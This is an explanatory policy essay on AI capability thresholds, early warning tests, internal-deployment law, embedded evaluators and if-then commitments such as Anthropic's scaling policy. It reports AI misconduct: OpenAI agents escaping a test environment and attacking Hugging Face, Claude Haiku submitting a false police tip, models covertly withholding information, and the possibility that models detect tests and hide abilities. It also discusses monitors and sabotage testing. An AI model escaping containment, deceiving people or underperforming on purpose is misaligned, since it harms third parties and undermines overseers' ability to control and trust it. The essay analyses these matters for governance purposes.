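Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The AI must help them both to make or obtain a weapon and to use it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy gives no number for "significantly", but a model that explains the relevant biology without being useful in the laboratory would probably stay below the threshold.

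Anthropic revised its separate threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The earlier version applied to models that could give substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. The new version applies if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. This is easier to judge than "substantial help", because evaluators can ask what such a specialist contributes and whether the model can do the same.

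The most demanding practical test of the threshold for known weapons is a trial in which novices work with a harmless stand-in. If 15 of 50 novices succeed with the model and five of 50 succeed without it, the model has tripled the success rate. Someone must still decide whether that counts as significant help, and how well success with a harmless microbe predicts success with a dangerous one. Karnofsky suggests a useful comparison group of novices whom a human expert advises remotely. If the expert's advice makes little difference, a model that is only as helpful as the expert is less worrying.

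Such a trial is slow and expensive, so developers need an early-warning level that they can check quickly. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, suggests sets of questions about laboratory work for this check. On one of them, ProtocolQA, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. The template leaves the warning score blank. If a developer chose 60%, a model like o1-preview would go on to the trial, while one like GPT-4o would need no further tests.

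The template also asks for a second score, the developer's best estimate of what a truly dangerous model would achieve. The gap between the two scores is a buffer, measured in test points. Once every new model passes the warning score, the quick test no longer shows which models need a trial, and the developer has to find a harder test. Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer in effective compute but dropped it in 2024 because the science of evaluations could not yet support a precise figure.

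### False alarms and missed crossings

Early warnings are often wrong, even when the test is good. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models truly cross a threshold. A test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980:

- real alarms: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- false alarms: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- all alarms: 18 + 49 = 67

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real, and the test misses two dangerous models. Most alarms are false because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. The test wrongly flags 5% of the 980 harmless models, which is 49, and correctly flags 90% of the 20 dangerous ones, which is 18. If 200 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same test would give 180 real alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% would be real. A developer whose models are all close to the threshold should therefore take an alarm more seriously than a regulator who screens the whole industry.

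A missed crossing usually does more damage than a false alarm, because a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction within days but nobody can undo an epidemic. Still, frequent false alarms hold back useful products, and staff may learn to ignore the next alarm. In cybersecurity, false alarms also hurt defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work at first.

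A developer loses sales from a false alarm, but the public would bear most of the damage from a missed crossing, so a company that sets its own threshold has a reason to set it too high. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments, academics and civil society help set thresholds, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. This makes sense for choosing error rates, which is a question of values, but outsiders would still need the developer's data to know what those rates are.

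### A cheap response first

A rule can trigger a cheap measure on a weak signal and require strong evidence for a costly one. In the example of the 67 alarms, suppose each real crossing carries a 0.5% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $500 million. A strong response that removes the whole risk at $200 million per alarm would cost $13.4 billion in total, more than the $9 billion in expected losses it would avoid. A light response at $10 million per alarm would cost $670 million and avoid $900 million in expected losses even if it removed only a tenth of the risk.

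The developer can then run a second, independent test on the 67 flagged models. If it is as accurate as the first, it flags about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and two or three of the 49 harmless ones, so 87% of the remaining alarms are real. The strong response now costs about $3.7 billion and avoids $8.1 billion. These figures are invented, but the result holds for a wide range of costs. The second test also misses about two dangerous models that the first test caught, which is a reason to keep some of the light measures in place after a negative result. If both tests fail to draw out the same hidden ability, they are not independent and the second adds little.

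Newman and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level above it. Google thought a new version might reach the critical level within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

OpenAI went through both steps with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened security, monitored every use of the model as an agent and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Meanwhile, it gathered stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also used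 two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). If the company had waited for confirmation before starting on safeguards, it would have had only two days to prepare them or would have had to postpone the release. The wording "cannot rule out" let it start earlier, because doubt was enough to trigger the first response.

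### Disputes over a crossing

Anthropic's rate threshold shows how long people can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the staff survey behind it was too small and its questions too coarse. In August the company still judged the threshold unmet, according to a summary on Webull, a trading platform. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements.

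METR's November estimate did not settle whether the threshold had been met, because the threshold is a doubling and the estimate's range extends to both sides of it. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 9 Anthropic wrote, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. A day later it told investors that the company had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true, because the first concerned one model and the second was based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

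Because the policy used the word "expect", Anthropic could decide before the measurements were conclusive. This helps when progress is fast, but outsiders can hardly check a company's expectations, and a less candid company could use the same word to delay a decision.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a developer's model has crossed its threshold. One option is to combine several triggers, so that a dispute over one does not delay the whole response. If the rule requires a positive result from only one of two independent tests, each as accurate as in the example, it catches nearly all 20 dangerous models but also flags about 96 harmless ones. If it requires both, it flags only two or three harmless models but misses about four dangerous ones. Requiring one positive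 test therefore suits a response that causes little disruption, while requiring both suits a more disruptive one.

Compute is useful in such a combination despite its faults. If all 20 dangerous models are among the 100 that took the most compute to train, a regulator can test only those 100, and the test gives 18 real alarms and four false ones. But better algorithms could produce a dangerous model outside the top 100, which the regulator would miss, so it has to lower the compute limit regularly or add another criterion for selecting models. The EU's law also lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ operations on other grounds, including its capabilities.

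Governments can make some preparations before experts agree on a threshold for danger, such as building the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated what governments could do in a range of AI crises and ranked the options under several decision rules. These two abilities ranked near the top under most of the rules. The evidence is slight, since the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice.

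## Detecting the jump in time

A trigger has no effect until someone who can act on it learns that a model has crossed it. The developer's staff can usually find out first, because they see the test results and use the model before its release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, expects the most advanced future systems to be used inside the company first as well. Outsiders have to rely on what the company discloses, or wait until the model affects people outside it.

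### Gaps in the law on internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, all as they stood in January 2026. Kwon and Casper worry about internal use partly because companies often loosen safeguards for it. Staff may work with a version that complies with any request, and an internal system may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs.

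Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model externally. Large developers must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and must send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. They must review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. The federal bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model leaves the developer's custody.

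The EU's rules may reach further. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and Kwon and Casper think most internal models would qualify once their developer connects them to tools and company systems. Nobody has tested that reading. *AI Behind Closed Doors* surveys more than 20 legal texts and concludes that in most of them "deploy" could include internal use. A court might agree, but a regulator could lose months if it had to win that argument before acting.

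Internal models also change without the version numbers that products have. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but if the company treats each change as minor, it has nothing to disclose until the next quarterly summary. The EU's code ties reassessment to events such as new tools or more computing power. This approach is better suited to rapid progress, though the company still judges whether a change is material.

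Officials can often demand detailed information, but they first need to know which company and which model to ask about. This is the hardest gap to close, because an internal model gives no outward sign that it exists. New York makes large developers register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their models. The quarterly summaries do not include the underlying test data, and regulators have no independent way to check them. In the EU, companies must provide detailed model reports only when they place a model on the market.

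### Signs of automated research

A regulator who cannot inspect each model could still watch how much of the research AI is doing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators for this. Several of them need only data that companies already have:

- the number of researchers, which may fall as AI takes over their work;
- the share of research spending that goes to computing power instead of people;
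- the way computing power is divided between training, experiments and running AI systems internally;
- the list of actions that AI systems may take without human approval;
- the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given test score.

Other indicators measure whether people can still oversee the work. A company can instruct a model to sabotage experiments in a closed copy of its systems and count how often its monitors notice. It can also record how many errors are later found in work done by AI, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues stress that the indicators are most useful together. Spending on computing power may rise only because chips cost more, but it would be a serious warning if the use of AI in major decisions grew while errors in its work increased.

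The efficiency indicator shows how long it takes to recognise an acceleration. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, it grows by 17% in one month and 59% in three. At twice that pace, it grows by 36% in one month and 152% in three. A measurement error of 20% would hide the difference after one month but not after three. At ten times the pace, efficiency would more than quadruple in a month. The change would then be obvious, but ten months of progress at today's pace would already have happened.

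Companies now publish some of these figures. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. OpenAI and Google have described their use of AI more loosely. Google says AI plays a part in almost all work that involves writing code, "to different degrees depending on the task", which could stay true even if the degree of automation changed completely.

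Even exact figures go out of date quickly. If the share of research that Anthropic's AI systems did largely on their own grew at a steady exponential rate from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, it nearly doubled every month, and a three-month-old figure would have been about a seventh of the current one.

It is also unclear how anyone should respond to the numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that error rates and the time taken to find errors are lagging indicators, and that Anthropic has not said what value of its published measures would trigger limits. The company's threshold for a doubled pace of progress is a separate test. Unless someone sets trigger levels in advance, a regulator could receive a worrying figure on time and still have no rule that applies to it.

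### What tests miss

Tests of research ability also have weaknesses. Most cover software engineering, and few cover choosing which ideas to pursue. They usually measure an AI system working alone, although people and AI may achieve more together.

More troublingly, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% after o3 was trained to avoid them. OpenAI cautioned that models were also getting better at noticing evaluations, which may have influenced the result. The same uncertainty applies to tests of dangerous skills, because a model that holds back looks the same as one that lacks the skill.

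Testers can also stop too early. Specialists at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. A low result is therefore more informative when several teams have had time to look for a higher one.

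### Two late discoveries

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long a developer can take to understand its own evidence. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the activity and 700 of them joined the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from Reuters. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarise OpenAI's account, and the Reuters reporting appears in *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* (Hindustan Times). OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

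- May 26: models reached the open internet from a closed environment, and an internal OpenAI team noticed around that time.
- July 4: the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system, which OpenAI repaired.
- July 11–13: agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped them without knowing where they came from.
- July 16: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it.
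- July 18–19: OpenAI staff found evidence in their own logs that agents had escaped the test.
- About July 20: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face.
- July 21: OpenAI told the public.

Perez writes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it. The Reuters dates suggest that five or six days passed between the end of the intrusion and the discovery in the logs, and about four between Hugging Face's announcement and the companies' first contact. By Willison's account, OpenAI didn't learn that it was responsible until that contact, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack.

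The more important delay began in May, when OpenAI received a warning nearly eight weeks before it found the evidence in its logs. It later conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the agents lacked the automatic systems that review and block risky actions. Reuters' sources said OpenAI often runs many tests at once and staff sometimes struggle to monitor all the data.

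Anthropic was slower in a less serious case. In July 2026 its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The tip had ended up as spam, so the police had little reason to trace it.

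In both cases the recipient had part of the evidence and the developer had the rest. According to Reuters, Hugging Face's public announcement helped OpenAI connect the two. A quick notice from a victim can therefore be useful even when the victim cannot name the attacker.

### Incident reports, employees and government testers

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Kwon and Casper note that both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 days for other harms. The code's reporting duty covers the whole life of a model, including before release.

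These deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the Hugging Face intrusion from July 18, it would have expired on July 21, the day OpenAI publicly disclosed the intrusion anyway. A 15-day deadline would have expired on August 2. Neither would have shortened the eight weeks before July 18. Incident reports also miss a jump that has not yet caused an incident, so a model could gain a dangerous skill and go months without causing a reportable incident.

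Employees can report such a model before it does harm. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on the investigation. The RAISE Act has no equivalent. Even with protection, an employee has to recognise the problem, know that it matters legally and risk a career. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz fears that this will discourage others, whether or not the dismissals were justified. Regulators therefore can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, although one can be their fastest source of information.

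Government testers can compare models from several companies and may have classified knowledge of threats that a developer lacks. Perez reports that in the US they depend on voluntary agreements, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. The main weakness is timing, because a test shortly before release can come after weeks of internal use. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was announced six weeks after its internal use began. If AI progress were ten times faster, six weeks would bring more progress than a year does today.

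### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with continuing access to its systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that such evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees. AI evaluators so far work under contract, without the legal authority that bank supervisors have.

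Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted.

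Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's doubled pace of progress shows how these rights work in practice. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose the existence of the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

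OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope |
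| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may report the refusal.

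Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the assessors do not have it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Von Arx's objection matters particularly for late discoveries, because the team that noticed the models' internet access in May probably discussed it in messages before anyone wrote a formal report.

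Evaluators also depend on the companies they judge, which choose them and control their access. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, extends outside review to more companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its agreements with four firms support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In December the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to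 Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor who reviews a company's controls once a year could confirm that its monitoring exists, but would rarely be present when a model crosses a threshold.

METR has also tried reviewing AI systems without waiting for a release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the review periodically. Such reviews avoid the problem of laws that apply only at release, but the companies had to approve any private information METR published, and the report did not appear until May.

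### Which channels are fast enough

With the 26-week buffer from the earlier example, the whole response has 91 days at twice today's pace and about 18 days at ten times. The channels with a known delay would use up this much progress:

| Channel | Delay in days | Days of today's progress at twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report, imminent danger | 1 after discovery | 2 | 10 |
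| Incident report, New York | 3 after discovery | 6 | 30 |
| Incident report, California | 15 after discovery | 30 | 150 |
| Quarterly summary of internal use | up to 91 | up to 182 | up to 910 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 84 | 168 | 840 |

At twice today's pace, California's deadline would leave 76 of the 91 days for the rest of the response, provided the developer noticed the incident at once. A quarterly summary could use up all 91 days, and a full assessment like METR's would leave one week. Embedded evaluators are still the best outside channel at this speed because they can notice a change within days and don't have to wait for an incident, but they would have to give a warning before finishing a report.

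At ten times the pace, a week's delay in noticing, like the one between the start of the Hugging Face intrusion and its discovery in OpenAI's logs, would use up more than a third of the 18 days available. A report 72 hours after the discovery would leave about eight days to assess the danger, decide on a measure and carry it out. A delay like the one that began in May would last almost three times as long as the whole period.

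Only automatic monitoring inside the company could reliably detect such a fast change in time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI agents leave extensive logs and can be monitored continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable for human staff. But a company may hesitate to pass on an alert. Embedded evaluators could receive each serious alert at the same time as the company and test the monitors with planted misbehaviour. They would also need the right to warn a named official within a day, without waiting for redactions.

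## Tying a threshold to an obligation

A warning can reach the right official within a day and still achieve nothing if nobody has to act on it. If-then commitments create that duty in advance by requiring specific safeguards once a model crosses a threshold.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes one commitment in detail. A model reaches the threshold if it could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with.

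By the time a model crosses this threshold, its developer must be able to reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice from it and make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain its weights. A developer that can't do both may not deploy or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development as soon as warning signs appear. Publishing the weights would immediately break the commitment.

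Faster progress makes the deadline harder to meet. If the safeguards take nine months to build and AI improves at twice today's pace, the developer has to start building them when the model would still be 18 months away from the threshold at today's pace.

Someone also has to check the result. Specialists called red teams can test the safeguards by trying to break them. For other checks, Karnofsky looked first to company boards and outside auditors, and later to regulators. In September 2024, he thought the practices might be mature enough for regulation in about two years.

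### Why people who disagree could accept one

Karnofsky's main argument is that the commitment suits both people who expect the danger soon and people who doubt it will ever come. The first group gets safeguards in time, while the second expects the commitment to require little more than testing.

Suppose the tests cost $10 million, the safeguards cost $1 billion, and a dangerous model without safeguards would do $10 billion of damage. Someone who sees a 90% chance that a model will cross the threshold expects a net benefit of about $8.1 billion from the rule. Someone who puts the chance at 5% still expects $440 million (0.05 × $9 billion, minus the cost of the tests). Both can agree to the rule even though their estimates differ by a factor of 18. But they have to agree on how much damage a model past the threshold would do without safeguards, and the tests have to show clearly when a model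 has crossed it.

The commitment is also useful before a model crosses the threshold. It gives test designers something definite to look for and lets a company plan its hiring around when it expects to need each safeguard. Karnofsky thought it poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. He also warned against assuming that such commitments would be ready if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years.

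### How the commitments fared

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because the model might have been able to help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

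Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success in its announcement of the policy's third version. The policy pushed the company to build better safeguards, which proved affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required companies to publish frameworks of their own.

The obligations also changed as the thresholds came closer. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Claude Opus 4 came out without those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to Anthropic's online version history, the company also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard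 on May 14, 2025, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been sensible, but both made Anthropic's obligations easier to meet when they fell due that month.

A second weakness was that nobody could tell when some thresholds had been crossed. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the tests no longer showed whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. The company applied the safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking governments and rivals to do the same.

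Automated research raised the same problem. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the first of its two thresholds for AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to set out the risks of models with misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. It had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its stronger models without waiting for them to cross the threshold, which is a good way to handle an unclear threshold. Version 3 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks after the Opus 4.6 judgment.

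### What version 3 changed about pausing

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

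A duty to delay remains in two situations, both of which concern a "highly capable" model, one that could dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

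Neither covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Version 3.1, from April 2026, clarifies that Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses, but a company doesn't need a policy to do that.

The old promise had exceptions too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others lagged behind, but it now starts from weaker ones and tightens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The change affects future safeguards, such as protecting weights against theft by states, and the company kept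 the ones already in place.

Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer stops while its competitors carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company may also be unable to build some safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

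Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a halt. Every rule of this kind creates the same incentive, so a severe consequence can make the detection of a jump less reliable.

Karnofsky, who had made the public case for if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on version 3. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the policy had read as an unconditional promise and could easily have stated its condition. The critics are more convincing about the first year, when the only exception was for an extreme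 emergency. Their case is weaker for the period after October 2024, when the policy had a broader exception, although it was in a footnote.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the promise. But people had relied on that promise, and he thinks they will now find it harder to trust Anthropic or any similar agreement between companies and governments. Williams and Freund regret that a company will no longer show it takes a risk seriously by halting its own work. They expect a report that calls the risk unacceptable and still justifies a release to attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their policies without offering anything in return.

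They nevertheless came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. That is reasonable for a single company, but it is a warning to anyone relying on such promises that a company may not take the final step, stopping work, when doing so becomes expensive. Karnofsky had already written in 2024 that voluntary commitments should not be expected to hold back companies racing towards large commercial opportunities.

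In place of its old promise, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If part of their justification for going ahead is that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve. An outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and has important redactions. The reviewer receives the report within a week after the board does and has 30 days to comment, so the public could wait 37 days for a second opinion. If AI were advancing twice as fast as it is today, it would make as much progress in those 37 days as it now makes in more than ten weeks.

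### The threshold Anthropic declared in November

The first major test of the new version came on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company made this forecast-based judgement in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Successive drafts of the prospectus show the company becoming less sure that it would notice an acceleration in time. In October it warned investors that it might recognise one only afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

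Anthropic may have crossed the threshold long before the declaration. Zinner reports that METR calculated, from figures in Anthropic's private August report, that progress was running at 1.97 times the normal rate, just short of the required doubling. METR thought it plausible that the crossing had come by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic doubted it. If it had, the declaration came at least 118 days after the crossing. At twice the normal pace, the company would have made almost 34 weeks of normal progress in that time, more than the 26-week buffer in the earlier example.

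No halt followed, because version 3 does not tie one to this threshold. Under the plan in the policy, Anthropic must:

- keep complete logs of its important AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- pursue ambitious research on security;
- test its models systematically for misaligned behaviour;
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them;
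- publish its progress, subject to outside review.

These measures are useful, but Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, long before November. The harder requirements, such as controls that even the chief executive could not bypass, are only recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At the end of the month, Amodei announced a delay to the next training run and a short wait before new models could work on their successors. He presented both as voluntary, not as required by the threshold. The commitment therefore led to a declaration and some monitoring, but left the decision to slow down to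 the company's leaders.

### Thresholds that people would once have written

Some critics of the AI companies propose applying if-then commitments retroactively, by asking what rule a careful person would have written in 2020, before anyone had a product to protect. One plausible rule would have been to stop if an AI deceived people or pretended to share their goals. Models, including OpenAI's o3, have since done this in tests. The critics conclude that companies should pause now, at least until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed.

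The argument exposes a weakness, because the people who write each new threshold have become used to the last one, and the companies that write them lose money if they set them low. But people in 2020 also knew less about which abilities were dangerous. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a reason for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company concluded that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and decided that reaching that level would lead to further testing instead.

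One fair way to apply the argument is to require a company to give a reason whenever it raises or drops a threshold. New evidence that the capability does less harm than people feared is a good reason, but the cost of the safeguards is not, because the company knew about it when it made the promise. By that standard, the 2024 change looks defensible. Removing the first threshold for AI research is harder to defend, because the company had just said it was struggling to rule out that the threshold had been crossed.

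### Pausing together

If competition is the obstacle to pausing, companies could agree to pause at the same time. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
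3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

Under version 3, Anthropic has to judge whether its rivals are being careful before it decides how careful to be. If every company did this, each might wait for the others. The third step solves this problem by giving them all the same signal. The drawback is that rivals also learn that the capability is possible and perhaps where to look for it. A notice could name the type of work to pause without saying how the model acquired the skill.

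Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the loosest, each company decides for itself and only public pressure makes it pause. In the second, companies sign an agreement. In the third, they hire a single auditor to test all their models, and they agree to pause if any model fails. In the last, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

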